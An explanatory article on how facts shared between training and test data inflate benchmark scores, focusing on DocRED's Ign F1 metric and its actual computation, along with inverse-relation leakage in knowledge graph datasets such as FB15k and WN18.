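# Train-test fact overlap in benchmarks, and how Ign F1 and similar metrics correct for it

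## Benchmarks, splits and relational facts

Train-test fact overlap occurs when the same fact appears in both the training data and the test data of a machine-learning model. A test score should show how well the model handles new material, but a model that met a fact in training may be able to reproduce it without using the test text, which makes the score too high. There is a standard remedy in relation extraction, the task of turning statements in text into database entries. *DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large dataset for this task together with Ign F1, a score that tries to exclude the shared facts. Similar problems arise in question answering, name recognition, and the testing of large language models, whose training text may contain the test questions themselves.

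### Splits and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed way of scoring. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the procedure as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders use the training set however they like, and ranking the models on the test set. Most benchmarks add a development set, or devset. According to a Stanford University textbook chapter on classification, developers usually fit the model to the training set, use the devset to tune its settings and choose the best version, and only then run that version on the unseen test set. If they chose between versions by test score instead, part of the winner's lead would come from luck on those particular examples.

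People use a model's test score to predict how well it will do on new data. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines generalization error as the expected loss on a random future example, and treats the held-out test set as a statistical sample for estimating it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes it as the error a model would show on an infinite stream of new examples from the same source. So a model that finds 60% of the facts in a thousand unseen articles should find about 60% in the next thousand articles of that kind. This prediction holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases and the test cases are as new to the model as the future ones will be, and fact overlap puts the second condition in doubt.

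Benchmark scores predict performance on new data less reliably in practice than in theory. The Max Planck essay reports that in image classification, the ranking of models carried over well from one dataset to another, but the accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. Even a few points of inflation from train-test overlap can affect the ranking, though, because overlap need not help every model equally. A model that retains more of its training data gains more from overlap and can overtake a model that is better at reading.

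### Facts in a short document

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Information Extraction*, define relation extraction as finding and classifying semantic relations among the entities in a text. The output is a list of relational facts, which are triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Golden Gate Park, location, San Francisco). Large collections of these facts are called knowledge graphs.

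Yao and colleagues give a five-sentence example, the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Kungliga Hovkapellet. The first sentence gives the orchestra's English name, the Royal Court Orchestra, and describes it as a Swedish orchestra that once belonged to the Royal Court in Stockholm, Sweden's capital. According to the fourth sentence, it gave public concerts at Riddarhuset in Stockholm from 1731. According to the fifth, it has been part of the Royal Swedish Opera's company since 1773. Annotators recorded 19 triples for this passage, including (Kungliga Hovkapellet, part of, Royal Swedish Opera), which comes directly from the fifth sentence, and (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden).

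No sentence states the Riddarhuset triple. A reader has to combine the fourth sentence, which places Riddarhuset in Stockholm, with the first, which identifies Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. Yao and colleagues built DocRED around inferences of this sort, and they estimate that at least 40.7% of its facts can only be extracted from several sentences together.

A mention is one occurrence of an entity's name in a text. "Kungliga Hovkapellet" and "Royal Court Orchestra" are mentions of the same entity, so a program that compares facts by name has to treat them as equivalent.

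Annotators could keep a triple only if the document supported it without outside knowledge, but models don't have to follow this rule. If (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) also appeared in a model's training data, the model could output the triple from the two names alone and get the same score as a model that inferred it from both sentences.

### Precision, recall and F1

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a relation extractor because nearly all pairs of entities in a document are unrelated. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 393.6 entity pairs per document, each with 97 possible labels including "no relation", which makes about 38,000 candidate triples. In its count, 97.1% of the pairs have no relation, so a program that output nothing would be about 97% accurate without finding any facts.

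Researchers therefore use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true facts that the model finds. Suppose a model outputs 16 triples for the orchestra article, and 12 of them are among the 19 that the annotators recorded. Its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/19, or 63%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

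Here that gives 69%. The same number comes from doubling the correct predictions and dividing by the predictions plus the true facts: 24/35.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that output a single correct triple for the orchestra article would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. The ordinary average would be 53%, while F1 is 10%. DocRED's scoring program adds up the counts from all documents in the test set before calculating precision and recall, so documents with many facts affect the score more than documents with few.

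Yao and colleagues gave 100 test documents to a new group of crowd workers to see how high a score could go. Measured against the original labels, the workers reached 89.7% precision, 86.3% recall and 88.0% F1, while a model reached 54.1% F1. The human score is probably slightly high, since the workers started from the same kind of machine suggestions as the original annotators. The model score is old, and by 2022 a leading system that Tan and colleagues ran scored about 64% on the development set.

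### How Yao and colleagues built DocRED

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Document-level Relation Extraction (2016-2023)* (2023), there was no large, general-purpose, human-labelled dataset for extracting relations from whole documents before 2019. The best-known human-labelled dataset, BC5CDR, covered 1,500 biomedical documents and only one relation, between chemicals and the diseases they induce. A general dataset had 38,000 candidate facts per document, too many to label from scratch, so Yao and colleagues had machines propose facts and people correct them.

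The proposals came mainly from distant supervision, which labels text automatically using an existing database of facts. According to course slides from the University of Washington, the method assumes that if two entities stand in a certain relation, any sentence containing both is likely to express it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with birthplaces. Given a database that lists Edwin Hubble with Marshfield and Albert Einstein with Ulm, a program collects every sentence that names one of these pairs and treats it as an example of "born in". This takes almost no manual work, but the labels are often wrong. For example, a sentence about an Einstein monument in Ulm would also get the birthplace label.

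For DocRED the text was the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles, and the database was Wikidata, the structured knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia. The work went in four stages:

1. Software found the names in each introduction, linked them to Wikidata items and looked up which relations Wikidata records between those items. Yao and colleagues dropped documents with fewer than 128 words, four entities or four relations. From the roughly 107,000 that remained they drew 5,053 at random for human annotation, and kept the 96 most frequent relation types.
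2. Annotators corrected the names and grouped the mentions that refer to the same entity.
3. Software linked each mention to a set of candidate Wikidata items, this time casting a wider net so as not to miss relations.
4. Annotators reviewed the proposed triples, deleted wrong ones, added any they noticed were absent, and marked the sentences that support each triple. They saw on average 19.9 proposals per document from Wikidata and 7.8 from relation extraction models, and kept 57.2% and 48.2% of them.

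DocRED has about 12.5 triples per document. Tan and colleagues later showed that its labelling procedure left many true triples unlabelled, which affects how to interpret any score on the dataset.

A random split put 3,053 of the annotated documents in the training set, 1,000 in the development set and 1,000 in the test set. The test labels are still private, so *Relation as a Prior* (2025), which uses DocRED to evaluate a method based on large language models, could not report statistics for the test set. Developers submit their predictions to a public competition that Yao and colleagues set up. Keeping the labels private prevents developers from tuning a model on the test answers, but facts from the test set can still appear, with their labels, in training documents.

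Yao and colleagues also released the other 101,873 documents with machine-made labels only. This distantly supervised set holds 881,298 distinct facts, and researchers can train on it instead of the human-labelled documents or before them. Its labels are much noisier than the human ones. When annotators checked the Wikidata proposals in the fourth stage, they rejected 41.4% of those whose two entities shared a sentence and 61.8% of those whose entities did not. The large set used a somewhat different linking program, so these figures are only a rough guide to its error rate. None of its documents is among the 5,053, but its text comes from the same encyclopedia and its labels from the same knowledge base.

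### Why the same facts keep turning up

Yao and colleagues count relation instances separately from relational facts. An instance is a triple in a particular document, and a fact is a distinct triple, however many documents contain it. If ten articles each support (Stockholm, country, Sweden), there are ten instances of one fact. Dividing the number of instances by the number of facts gives the average number of times each fact appears in the dataset.

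| Part of DocRED | Documents | Instances | Distinct facts | Instances per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,000 | 12,332 | 11,790 | 1.05 |
| Test | 1,000 | 12,842 | 12,101 | 1.06 |
| Training | 3,053 | 38,269 | 34,715 | 1.10 |
| All human-labelled | 5,053 | 63,427 | 56,354 | 1.13 |
| Distantly supervised | 101,873 | 1,508,320 | 881,298 | 1.71 |

Repetition grows with the number of documents, as one would expect if some facts are common and others rare. Each new article about a Swedish institution may mention Stockholm and Sweden together again, while the harpist who joined the orchestra in the 1850s may never come up again. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because its labels are machine-generated. DocRED is not extreme. By the same counts, TACRED, a dataset of sentences about particular people and organisations, has 21,773 instances of only 5,976 facts,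 an average of more than 3.5 instances per fact.

The counts also show that some facts appear in more than one part of the split. The distinct facts in training, development and test, counted separately, add up to 58,606, but the whole human-labelled set has only 56,354. The difference of 2,252 comes from facts that the sum counts two or three times, so between 1,126 and 2,252 facts appear in at least two parts. This range is rough because the published instance counts for the three parts exceed the published total by 16, and it depends on the rule for deciding when two triples are the same fact. It also includes some facts shared only by development and test, which a model cannot memorise during training.

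A random split is very likely to put common facts in both training and test documents. If a fact in a test document appears in exactly one other annotated document, there is about a 60% chance that the other document is in training, because about 60% of the annotated documents went there. If the fact appears in three other documents, the chance that at least one of them is in training rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Splitting by fact instead of by document would be awkward, since each document contains a dozen triples and all documents that share a triple would have to go on the same side. Yao and colleagues call the overlap "inevitable" because different documents are likely to share many common facts.

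Yao and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the relations of shared facts during training instead of inferring them from the document, and so do better on the development and test sets "in an undesirable way". They therefore reported Ign F1 beside the ordinary F1 for every model they tested.

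## What counts as the same fact

Counting shared facts requires a rule for deciding when a test triple and a training triple are the same fact. The definition is short: two triples are the same fact if they have the same head entity, the same relation and the same tail entity, in that order. A test fact is seen if it matches at least one training fact, and the size of the overlap is

overlap = (test facts that match a training fact) / (all test facts)

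The definition is harder to apply because documents contain names rather than entities. Two people can share a name, and one orchestra can have two names, so which facts count as the same can depend on the matching rule.

### Shared texts, entities, pairs and answers

Training and test data can share facts without sharing text. A training article about Stockholm's palaces could support (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) without having a sentence in common with the article on the Kungliga Hovkapellet. A search for matching word sequences, a common way to look for test items in web-scale training data, would not find this overlap. If the Kungliga Hovkapellet article itself appeared in both sets, it would be a duplicate document. All 19 of its triples would overlap, and a model could recall the wording as well as the facts.

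The training and test sets can also share an entity without sharing a fact. A model trained on (Uppsala, country, Sweden) may guess Sweden more readily for other Swedish-looking names, but it has not learned that Riddarhuset is in Sweden.

Triples that share both entities but differ in relation are harder to classify. If the training data contain (Stockholm, capital of, Sweden) and the test fact is (Stockholm, country, Sweden), the triples differ, but the training fact implies the test fact. Other relations often connect the same pair without one implying the other. Many people die in the town where they were born, for example, but a place of birth doesn't establish a place of death.

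Shared answer strings matter mostly in question answering, where the output is text. For example, "Stockholm" answers both "What is the capital of Sweden?" and "Where is Riddarhuset?". A model trained on only the first question has been trained to output the answer to the second, but not on the fact that Riddarhuset is in Stockholm.

*Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) sorts test relations into three classes. A test relation is an exact match if the same triple appears in the training set. It is a partial match if its head or its tail appears in the same position in a training triple with the same relation. Otherwise it is new. For example, (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) is a partial match if the training set contains (Uppsala, country, Sweden), because Sweden is the tail of "country" in both. When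 a relation has a few very common tails, as "country" does, most test facts will be at least partial matches, so the label indicates little. The classes also ignore pairs that recur under a different relation, so (Stockholm, country, Sweden) can still count as new when the training set contains (Stockholm, capital of, Sweden).

Taillé and colleagues compare the words in the text, so different facts can count as the same one. In ACE05, one of the datasets they examined, the head or tail of a relation is often a word such as "it", "which" or "people". Two sentences that both relate "it" to "people" can match exactly even though they are about different things. ACE05 and CoNLL04 both have about 23% exact matches, but those in CoNLL04 are much more likely to be real shared facts because its entities are mostly proper names. DocRED labels named entities, so it mostly avoids this problem.

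### DocRED's matching rule

The scoring program that Yao and colleagues published with DocRED decides which test facts are seen by comparing names. It works as follows:

1. For each labelled triple in a training document, the program collects the names of all the head's mentions in that document, and the names of all the tail's mentions.
2. It pairs every head name with every tail name, adds the relation, and stores each combination as a triple of text strings. Repeated combinations collapse into one.
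3. When a model correctly predicts a triple in a test document, the program forms the same kind of combinations from the names in the test document.
4. If at least one of these combinations is in the stored list, the fact counts as seen.

Suppose a training article supports (Kungliga Hovkapellet, part of, Royal Swedish Opera), and calls the orchestra "Kungliga Hovkapellet" and "Royal Court Orchestra" and the opera company "Royal Swedish Opera" and "Royal Opera". The program stores four string triples for this fact, one for each pair of names. The same fact in a test article that uses only "Royal Court Orchestra" and "Royal Opera" then counts as a match, even if the training article never put those two names in the same sentence.

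One match is enough, so entities with many names are more likely to match, but the spelling must be identical. The program doesn't remove articles or punctuation or convert names to lower case before comparing them, so "Royal Opera" and "the Royal Opera" are different strings. Yao and colleagues' baseline models receive the text in lower case, so two spellings that differ only in capital letters are the same input to those models, but the program treats them as different names.

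The program builds one list from the human-labelled training documents and another from the distantly supervised ones, and looks up each correct prediction in both. A test fact can therefore count as unseen in the human-labelled documents but seen in the much larger distantly supervised set. The program never merges the lists, although many researchers train on both sets.

### Names, aliases, inverses and chains

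String matching can produce false matches and miss real ones. The examples below are invented to show how the rule works.

Two people with the same name can produce a false match. One John Smith led the British Labour Party in the early 1990s, and another writes British comics. If a training document supports (John Smith, country of citizenship, United Kingdom) for the politician, the program will count the same triple for the comics writer as seen. The relation and both names have to match, so false matches are most likely with common names and broad relations. DocRED also gives each mention an entity type, such as person or location. The rule ignores it, but checking it wouldn't separate the two John Smiths because both are people.

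Whether this match is an error depends on the purpose. It is wrong as a count of shared facts, because the two facts are about different men. But a model that had memorised the link between the strings "John Smith" and "United Kingdom" would get the fact about the comics writer right without reading the article. If the aim is to exclude everything a model could produce from names alone, that fact should be excluded.

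The program counts a training fact as unseen if the test document uses an alias that never occurs in training. For example, a training document might use only "Kungliga Hovkapellet", while a test document states the same fact using only "Royal Court Orchestra". A model that has learned from some other text that both names belong to one orchestra could still recall the fact, and it would get credit for extracting it. Comparing Wikidata identifiers would avoid this, but DocRED's mentions have only sets of candidate items.

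Databases have the same problem when one entity has two entries. *VitaGraph* (2025), which cleans up a biomedical knowledge graph, counts it as leakage when a link hidden for a test entity appears in training under a duplicate entry for that entity. It also checked for reversed links and inconsistently named relations. Overall, it found substantial leakage in predicting protein interactions and new uses for drugs, but none in predicting side effects, where all the links came from a single source.

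Inverse facts are a harder case because they contain the same entity names but form different triples. Wikidata has both (Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart, father, Leopold Mozart) and (Leopold Mozart, child, Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart). Anyone who knows one knows the other, but the head and tail are swapped and the relation has a different name. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, DocRED's program counts the test fact as unseen. The same happens with a symmetric relation such as "spouse", where the two triples differ only in the order of the entities.

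Some test facts follow from two training facts together. For example, (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) follows from (Riddarhuset, located in, Stockholm) and (Stockholm, country, Sweden). Comparing triples one at a time does not detect this overlap.

Inverse facts and facts that follow from others do not count as fact overlap under the definition at the start of this section, because the triples are different. But a model could still produce them without reading the test text. The best evidence on how much this can inflate scores comes from knowledge graph completion.

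### Link prediction and filtered ranking

Knowledge graph completion means predicting the facts missing from a knowledge graph using the facts already in it. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues note in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) that more than 66% of the people in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had no recorded birthplace. Most models for this task are embedding models, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers and use these lists to calculate how plausible a (head, relation, tail) triple is. TransE, one of the simplest, tries to learn numbers that make the head's list plus the relation's list close to the tail's list for every true triple.

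The usual test is link prediction. Researchers hide the tail of a test triple, have the model score every entity in the graph as a possible replacement, and record the rank of the correct one. They then do the same for the head. The model has no document to read, so whatever it gets right comes from the training facts.

Researchers usually summarise the ranks with Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten, and Hits@1 is the share in which it ranks first. MRR is the average, across cases, of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank. A model that ranks the correct entity first in one case and fourth in another has an MRR of (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625.

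These measures need a correction because a question can have several right answers. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef et al., 2020) gives the example of a test triple (Tim Burton, film, Edward Scissorhands) in a dataset that also contains (Tim Burton, film, Alice in Wonderland). A model that ranks *Alice in Wonderland* first and *Edward Scissorhands* second has made no mistake, but its reciprocal rank is only 1/2. Filtered ranking removes every other answer that forms a known true triple in the training, development or test set before computing the rank, so *Edward Scissorhands* comes first and the reciprocal rank is 1.

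Filtering the ranks makes a large difference. When Akrami and colleagues tested RotatE, a 2019 embedding model, on the FB15k dataset, its MRR was 0.256 with raw ranks and 0.791 with filtered ones.

Filtered ranking removes known facts from the candidates ranked against the right answer, so that a model doesn't lose credit for ranking another true fact higher. Ign F1, as DocRED's program computes it, ignores known facts among the right answers, so that a model doesn't gain credit for recalling them. Filtering doesn't correct for leakage, because a test fact that follows trivially from the training data stays in the test and counts in full.

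The filter is also only as good as its list of known facts. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, trained four models on a random 10% of two large Freebase datasets, then filtered their answers against either that 10% or the full data. Filtering against the full data raised MRR by between 3.94% and 6.98%, because some true answers missing from the 10% had been counted as wrong. Even the full data were incomplete, so the effect of missing facts was probably larger. DocRED's list of seen facts has a similar limit, since it can contain only the triples that a person or program labelled in the training documents.

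### Inverse relations in FB15k and WN18

For several years, most papers on link prediction used the datasets FB15k and WN18. FB15k is a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, and WN18 is a subset of WordNet, a database of English word meanings, with 40,943 entities and 18 relations. In both datasets, no test triple appears in the training set, so there is no overlap if only identical triples count as the same fact.

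In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen measured how often the two entities of a test triple were already directly connected in the training data, in either direction and by any relation. This was true of 80.9% of test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18. They then built a model without embeddings that used only these direct links and learned which relations tend to occur together. On FB15k it reached an MRR of 0.791, compared with 0.659 for the best embedding model they ran.

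Dettmers and colleagues tried a simpler rule that uses only inverse relations. For each pair of relations, the rule checks how often a training triple (A, r1, B) has a reversed partner (B, r2, A) in the training set. Even perfect inverses will not always appear together there, because some partners are in the development or test set. They therefore set the threshold at 0.99 minus the share of the data outside the training set. That share is about 18% for FB15k, so two relations count as inverses if the partner is present at least about 81% of the time. At test time, the rule looks for a reversed partner and ranks that answer first if it finds one. Otherwise, it assigns a random rank.

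The rule had an MRR of 0.963 on WN18, higher than every embedding model in the comparison, and 0.660 on FB15k, where the best embedding model had 0.725. Its average rank on FB15k was much worse, 2,501 against 51 for Dettmers and colleagues' own model, ConvE, because it could not predict triples without a partner. MRR barely reflects how bad these ranks are, since ranks of 500 and 5,000 both add almost nothing to the score.

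Akrami and colleagues traced the inverses to Freebase, which stored each added fact in both directions, as in (A Room With A View, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, director of, A Room With A View). A random split then often put one direction in training and the other in the test set. Using Freebase's own list of reverse relations, they found that 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples, or 70.3%, had their reverse in the training set. This is lower than Toutanova and Chen's 80.9% because it excludes pairs connected only by some other relation. In WN18, 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples had their reverse in the training set. Of its 18 relations, 14 form inverse pairs, such as (Europe, has part, Estonia) and (Estonia, part of, Europe), and three more are symmetric.

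Akrami and colleagues object to these test triples because nobody would need to infer one direction of a fact from the other, even though the inference is valid. Both directions enter the graph together, so one is never known while the other is missing. They allow that some reverse facts are recorded separately in real data and that predicting those would be useful, but most of the reverse pairs in FB15k and WN18 did not arise that way.

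### FB15k-237 and WN18RR

Toutanova and Chen made a harder version of FB15k. They kept its 401 most frequent relations and compared the sets of entity pairs that each one connects. If the sets for two relations overlapped by at least 97%, in the same or the opposite direction, they kept only one of the relations. This left 237 relations, hence the name FB15k-237. They also deleted every development and test triple whose two entities had any direct link in training. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 by keeping one relation from each inverse pair, which left 11.

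The table shows filtered MRR on the original and corrected datasets. The scores for the inverse rule come from Dettmers and colleagues, and the others from Akrami and colleagues' own runs. AMIE is a program that finds logical rules in a knowledge graph, and ConvE, RotatE and TuckER are embedding models newer than TransE.

| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse rule | 0.660 | 0.010 | 0.963 | 0.35 |
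| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 |

The scores of the newer embedding models fell by half or more, and on FB15k-237 their lead over TransE almost disappeared. Some rankings reversed. ComplEx, another embedding model, beat TransE on FB15k with a Hits@10 of 83.2% to 62.4%, but trailed it on FB15k-237 by 42.3% to 47.5%. Years of apparent progress on FB15k had come largely from better prediction of inverse triples. Akrami and colleagues found that 94% of the FB15k test triples on which RotatE beat TransE on Hits@1 had a reverse or duplicate triple in training, compared with at most 78% of the whole test set.

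The drop reflects more than leakage, because the corrected datasets differ from the originals in other ways. FB15k-237 has fewer relations than FB15k and about a third as many test triples. Deleting every test triple whose entities had a direct link also removed some legitimate cases. Akrami and colleagues point out that a person's birthplace and place of death are often the same, and that predicting one when the graph contains the other is a real task. Toutanova and Chen had conceded that such links could occur in realistic use. A comparison within FB15k avoids these problems. ConvE's MRR was 0.734 on relations with redundant triples and 0.454 on relations without them. The gap is still large, though the relations without redundancy may also be harder for other reasons.

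### What the corrections missed

The inverse rule still gets 0.35 on WN18RR, even though the dataset was designed to defeat it, because WN18RR contains symmetric relations. Dettmers and colleagues removed one relation from each inverse pair, but a symmetric relation is its own inverse, so there was no second relation to remove. One symmetric relation, WordNet's "derivationally related form", connects words such as "question" and "inquire" and accounts for more than a third of WN18RR's training triples. Akrami and colleagues found that 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples (33.6%) still had their reverse in training, which is almost exactly the share that the inverse rule gets right. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), 212 entities in the test set never occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts practically impossible to predict.

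A dataset can also pass a check for one kind of redundancy and still contain another. The inverse rule scored only 0.01 on YAGO3-10, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia and WordNet that Dettmers and colleagues recommended as a replacement for FB15k. But its two largest relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", mostly connect the same athletes to the same teams. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples had a duplicate in training under the other relation. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on those two relations and 0.304 on the rest.

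Akrami and colleagues also identified relations that hold between every member of one group and every member of another, which they call Cartesian product relations. Freebase connects each city that has climate data to each of the twelve months, so a model that has seen most of the combinations can fill in the others without learning anything about climate. They tested a rule that finds relations in which more than 80% of the possible pairs are present and predicts all the remaining pairs. On nine such relations, the rule had an average Hits@10 of 98.3%, against 96.3% for TransE. These test facts are among the easiest in FB15k, but they are only partial matches on the scale of exact, partial and new, since neither the triple nor its reverse has to be in training.

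*KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) notes that FB15k-237 and WN18RR remain standard benchmarks. Freebase often records a fact with several parts, such as an award, its nominee and the nominated film, and FB15k-237 splits it into separate pairs. In a further criticism of FB15k-237, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues report that this splitting leads researchers to overestimate model performance substantially.

*KGATE* (2026), a newer program for training embedding models, tries to handle the different kinds of redundancy together. It searches for near-duplicate relations, near-duplicates in reverse, and Cartesian product relations, then deletes the redundant triples from the training set. It leaves the test set unchanged, so models are still tested on the difficult questions, although they lose some training data. DocRED's scoring program doesn't search for these redundancies. Inverse facts probably inflate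 scores less in DocRED than they did in FB15k, since a DocRED model can also find the answer in a document. But any inverse fact that the model recalls will still count as one it has read.

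## How Ign F1 is defined and computed

"Ign" is short for "ignore". Yao and colleagues define Ign F1 in one sentence, without a formula, as the F1 score "excluding those relational facts shared by the training and dev/test sets". The scoring program they published with DocRED removes seen facts from precision but leaves them in recall. The natural reading of their definition is instead the unseen-only F1, which is the F1 score on the test set after deleting the seen facts.

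### How papers describe the score

Most later papers repeat the 2019 sentence with small changes. *A Survey of Document-Level Information Extraction* (2023) says Ign F1 "excludes relational facts shared by the training and dev/test sets", and the wording in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Relation Correlation Enhancement* (2023) is almost the same. *Learning Logic Rules for Document-level Relation Extraction* (2021) describes it as an evaluation "with triples appearing in the training set excluded" to avoid information leakage. In *DORE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2022) call it F1 after "removing triples" that appear in both sets. A program written from these descriptions would compute the unseen-only F1.

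Some descriptions also differ on what the score excludes. *Improving Long Tailed Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2022) describes it as excluding entity pairs that appear in both training and test data. That would exclude more than the program does, because it would also exclude pairs that have a different relation in training. The error may come from the original paper, where Yao and colleagues refer to "overlap entity pairs" when discussing their results.

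The program that computes Ign F1 compares the test set with the training data alone. A test fact that appears in the development set but not in training therefore counts as unseen, even though developers choose their settings by development score. *Relation-Specific Attentions over Entity Mentions for Enhanced Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2022) instead describes the score as excluding facts shared by the training, development and test sets, which, taken literally, would cover only facts found in all three.

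Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, describes the official score correctly, noting that it "adjusts only precision".

### The official program

The program reads a file of predictions. Each prediction names a document, a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. It then works as follows:

1. It deletes repeated predictions and counts the rest. Call this number n. Predictions for documents outside the test set stay in the count, so they act as errors.
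2. It counts the predictions that match a labelled triple in the same document. Call this number c.
3. It looks up each correct prediction in the list of training facts, using the name-matching rule described earlier, and counts those it finds. Call this number s.
4. It divides c by n to get precision, and c by G, the number of labelled facts in the test set, to get recall. From these it computes the ordinary F1.
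5. It computes a second precision without the s seen facts, and combines it with the recall from step 4.

The second precision and the final score are

Ign precision = (c − s) / (n − s)

Ign F1 = 2 × Ign precision × recall / (Ign precision + recall), where recall = c / G

The second formula uses unadjusted recall, so a seen fact that the model correctly predicts is excluded from precision but still raises recall.

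DocRED's repository also contains a training script, which computes the same score while a model trains. Its evaluation function counts the unseen facts in the test labels and stores the total in a variable called total_recall_ignore, but never uses it. Some disabled lines nearby would have put candidate predictions into a separate list, leaving out the correct ones that are seen facts. One would need this list and the count to compute the unseen-only F1, so it looks as though the script once computed, or was meant to compute, the score that the paper describes. Yao and colleagues do not explain the change, which was not technically necessary because the scoring program has the test labels and could count the unseen facts among them.

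### Which facts and pairs the score keeps

Ign F1 keeps every fact in the test set. G, the number of gold facts, is the same for F1 and Ign F1 and includes every seen fact. Missing a seen fact therefore lowers recall as much as missing an unseen one.

Neither F1 nor Ign F1 counts the "no relation" class, so this class can't explain the difference between them, although the name "Ign F1" might suggest that it does. A prediction file lists only triples and leaves out pairs of entities that the model predicts are unrelated. For both scores, the training script counts the 96 real relations and skips number 0, which stands for "no relation". The script's IGNORE_INDEX constant only marks empty slots in a batch of training examples.

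Any triple that a model outputs for an unrelated entity pair counts as an error in both F1 and Ign F1, and so lowers precision.

### One set of predictions, four scores

Suppose a test set has 100 labelled facts, and 30 of them are seen. A model makes 90 predictions, of which 60 are correct, 27 of them seen facts and 33 unseen. It therefore found 90% of the seen facts and 47% of the unseen ones.

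| Score | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 60/90 = 0.667 | 60/100 = 0.600 | 0.632 |
| Ign F1 | 33/63 = 0.524 | 60/100 = 0.600 | 0.559 |
| Unseen-only F1 | 33/63 = 0.524 | 33/70 = 0.471 | 0.496 |
| Unseen-only F1, also without wrong predictions that match training facts | 33/57 = 0.579 | 33/70 = 0.471 | 0.520 |

Most papers say they report the unseen-only F1. In this example, that score is 0.136 lower than the ordinary F1, while Ign F1 is lower by only about half as much.

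The last row assumes that 6 of the model's 30 wrong predictions match training facts. This can happen when a test article names a singer and an opera company without saying that the singer worked for the company, and the model outputs "employer" because a training article said so. The program looks up only correct predictions in the training facts, so these 6 still count as errors in precision. It removes a recalled training fact from precision only when the test document supports it.

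Both ways of treating these six predictions can be defended. A relation extractor is supposed to report what the document supports, so a recalled fact that the document doesn't support is a mistake. But if the aim is to measure performance on facts that the training data could not supply, the six are as irrelevant as the 27 correct ones. Some of the six may also be correct, because DocRED's annotators left many true triples unlabelled. The choice is worth stating, since here it changes the score by more than two points.

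### Why Ign F1 never exceeds F1

Both scores use the same recall, so only precision can separate them. The difference between the two precisions is

c/n − (c − s)/(n − s) = s(n − c) / (n(n − s))

None of the terms on the right can be negative, because a model can't have more correct predictions than total predictions. So Ign precision is never higher than ordinary precision. With recall fixed, the harmonic mean increases with precision, so Ign F1 is never higher than F1. In the example, the difference in precision is (27 × 30)/(90 × 63), or 0.143.

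The formula also contains n − c, the number of wrong predictions, so the difference is zero when a model makes no errors, however many seen facts it found. If the same model's 30 wrong predictions are removed, its precision is 60/60, its Ign precision is 33/33, and both F1 and Ign F1 are 0.750. The unseen-only F1 is 0.641, since the model still finds only 33 of the 70 unseen facts. A model with perfect precision can therefore gain a lot from seen facts without Ign F1 correcting for it.

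Low recall hides the correction in another way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM with Relation Classifier for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B-Chat, a large language model, on DocRED. On the development set it reached a precision of 69.00% and a recall of 27.43%, with an F1 of 39.25% and an Ign F1 of 38.62%. If they used the official formula, it can be solved for the precision they don't report:

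Ign precision = (Ign F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − Ign F1)

This gives about 65.2%. Precision fell by almost four points, but the score fell by only 0.6, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs and here that was the uncorrected recall. The share of the model's correct predictions that were seen facts also follows from these figures:

s/c = (1 − Ign precision / precision) / (1 − Ign precision)

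The result is about 16%, or roughly one correct prediction in six. Someone looking only at the 0.6-point gap would probably guess much less.

### When Ign F1 exceeds the unseen-only F1

Ign F1 and the unseen-only F1 have the same precision, so the difference between them comes from recall. Overall recall is a weighted average:

recall = (share of facts that are seen) × (recall on seen facts) + (share that are unseen) × (recall on unseen facts)

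For the example this is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.471 = 0.6. An average of two numbers is above the lower one whenever the two differ. Ign F1 is therefore higher than the unseen-only F1 whenever the model finds a larger share of the seen facts than of the unseen ones. It is lower if the model does worse on seen facts, and the two are equal if recall is the same on both. (This assumes that the model found at least one unseen fact. Otherwise both scores are zero.)

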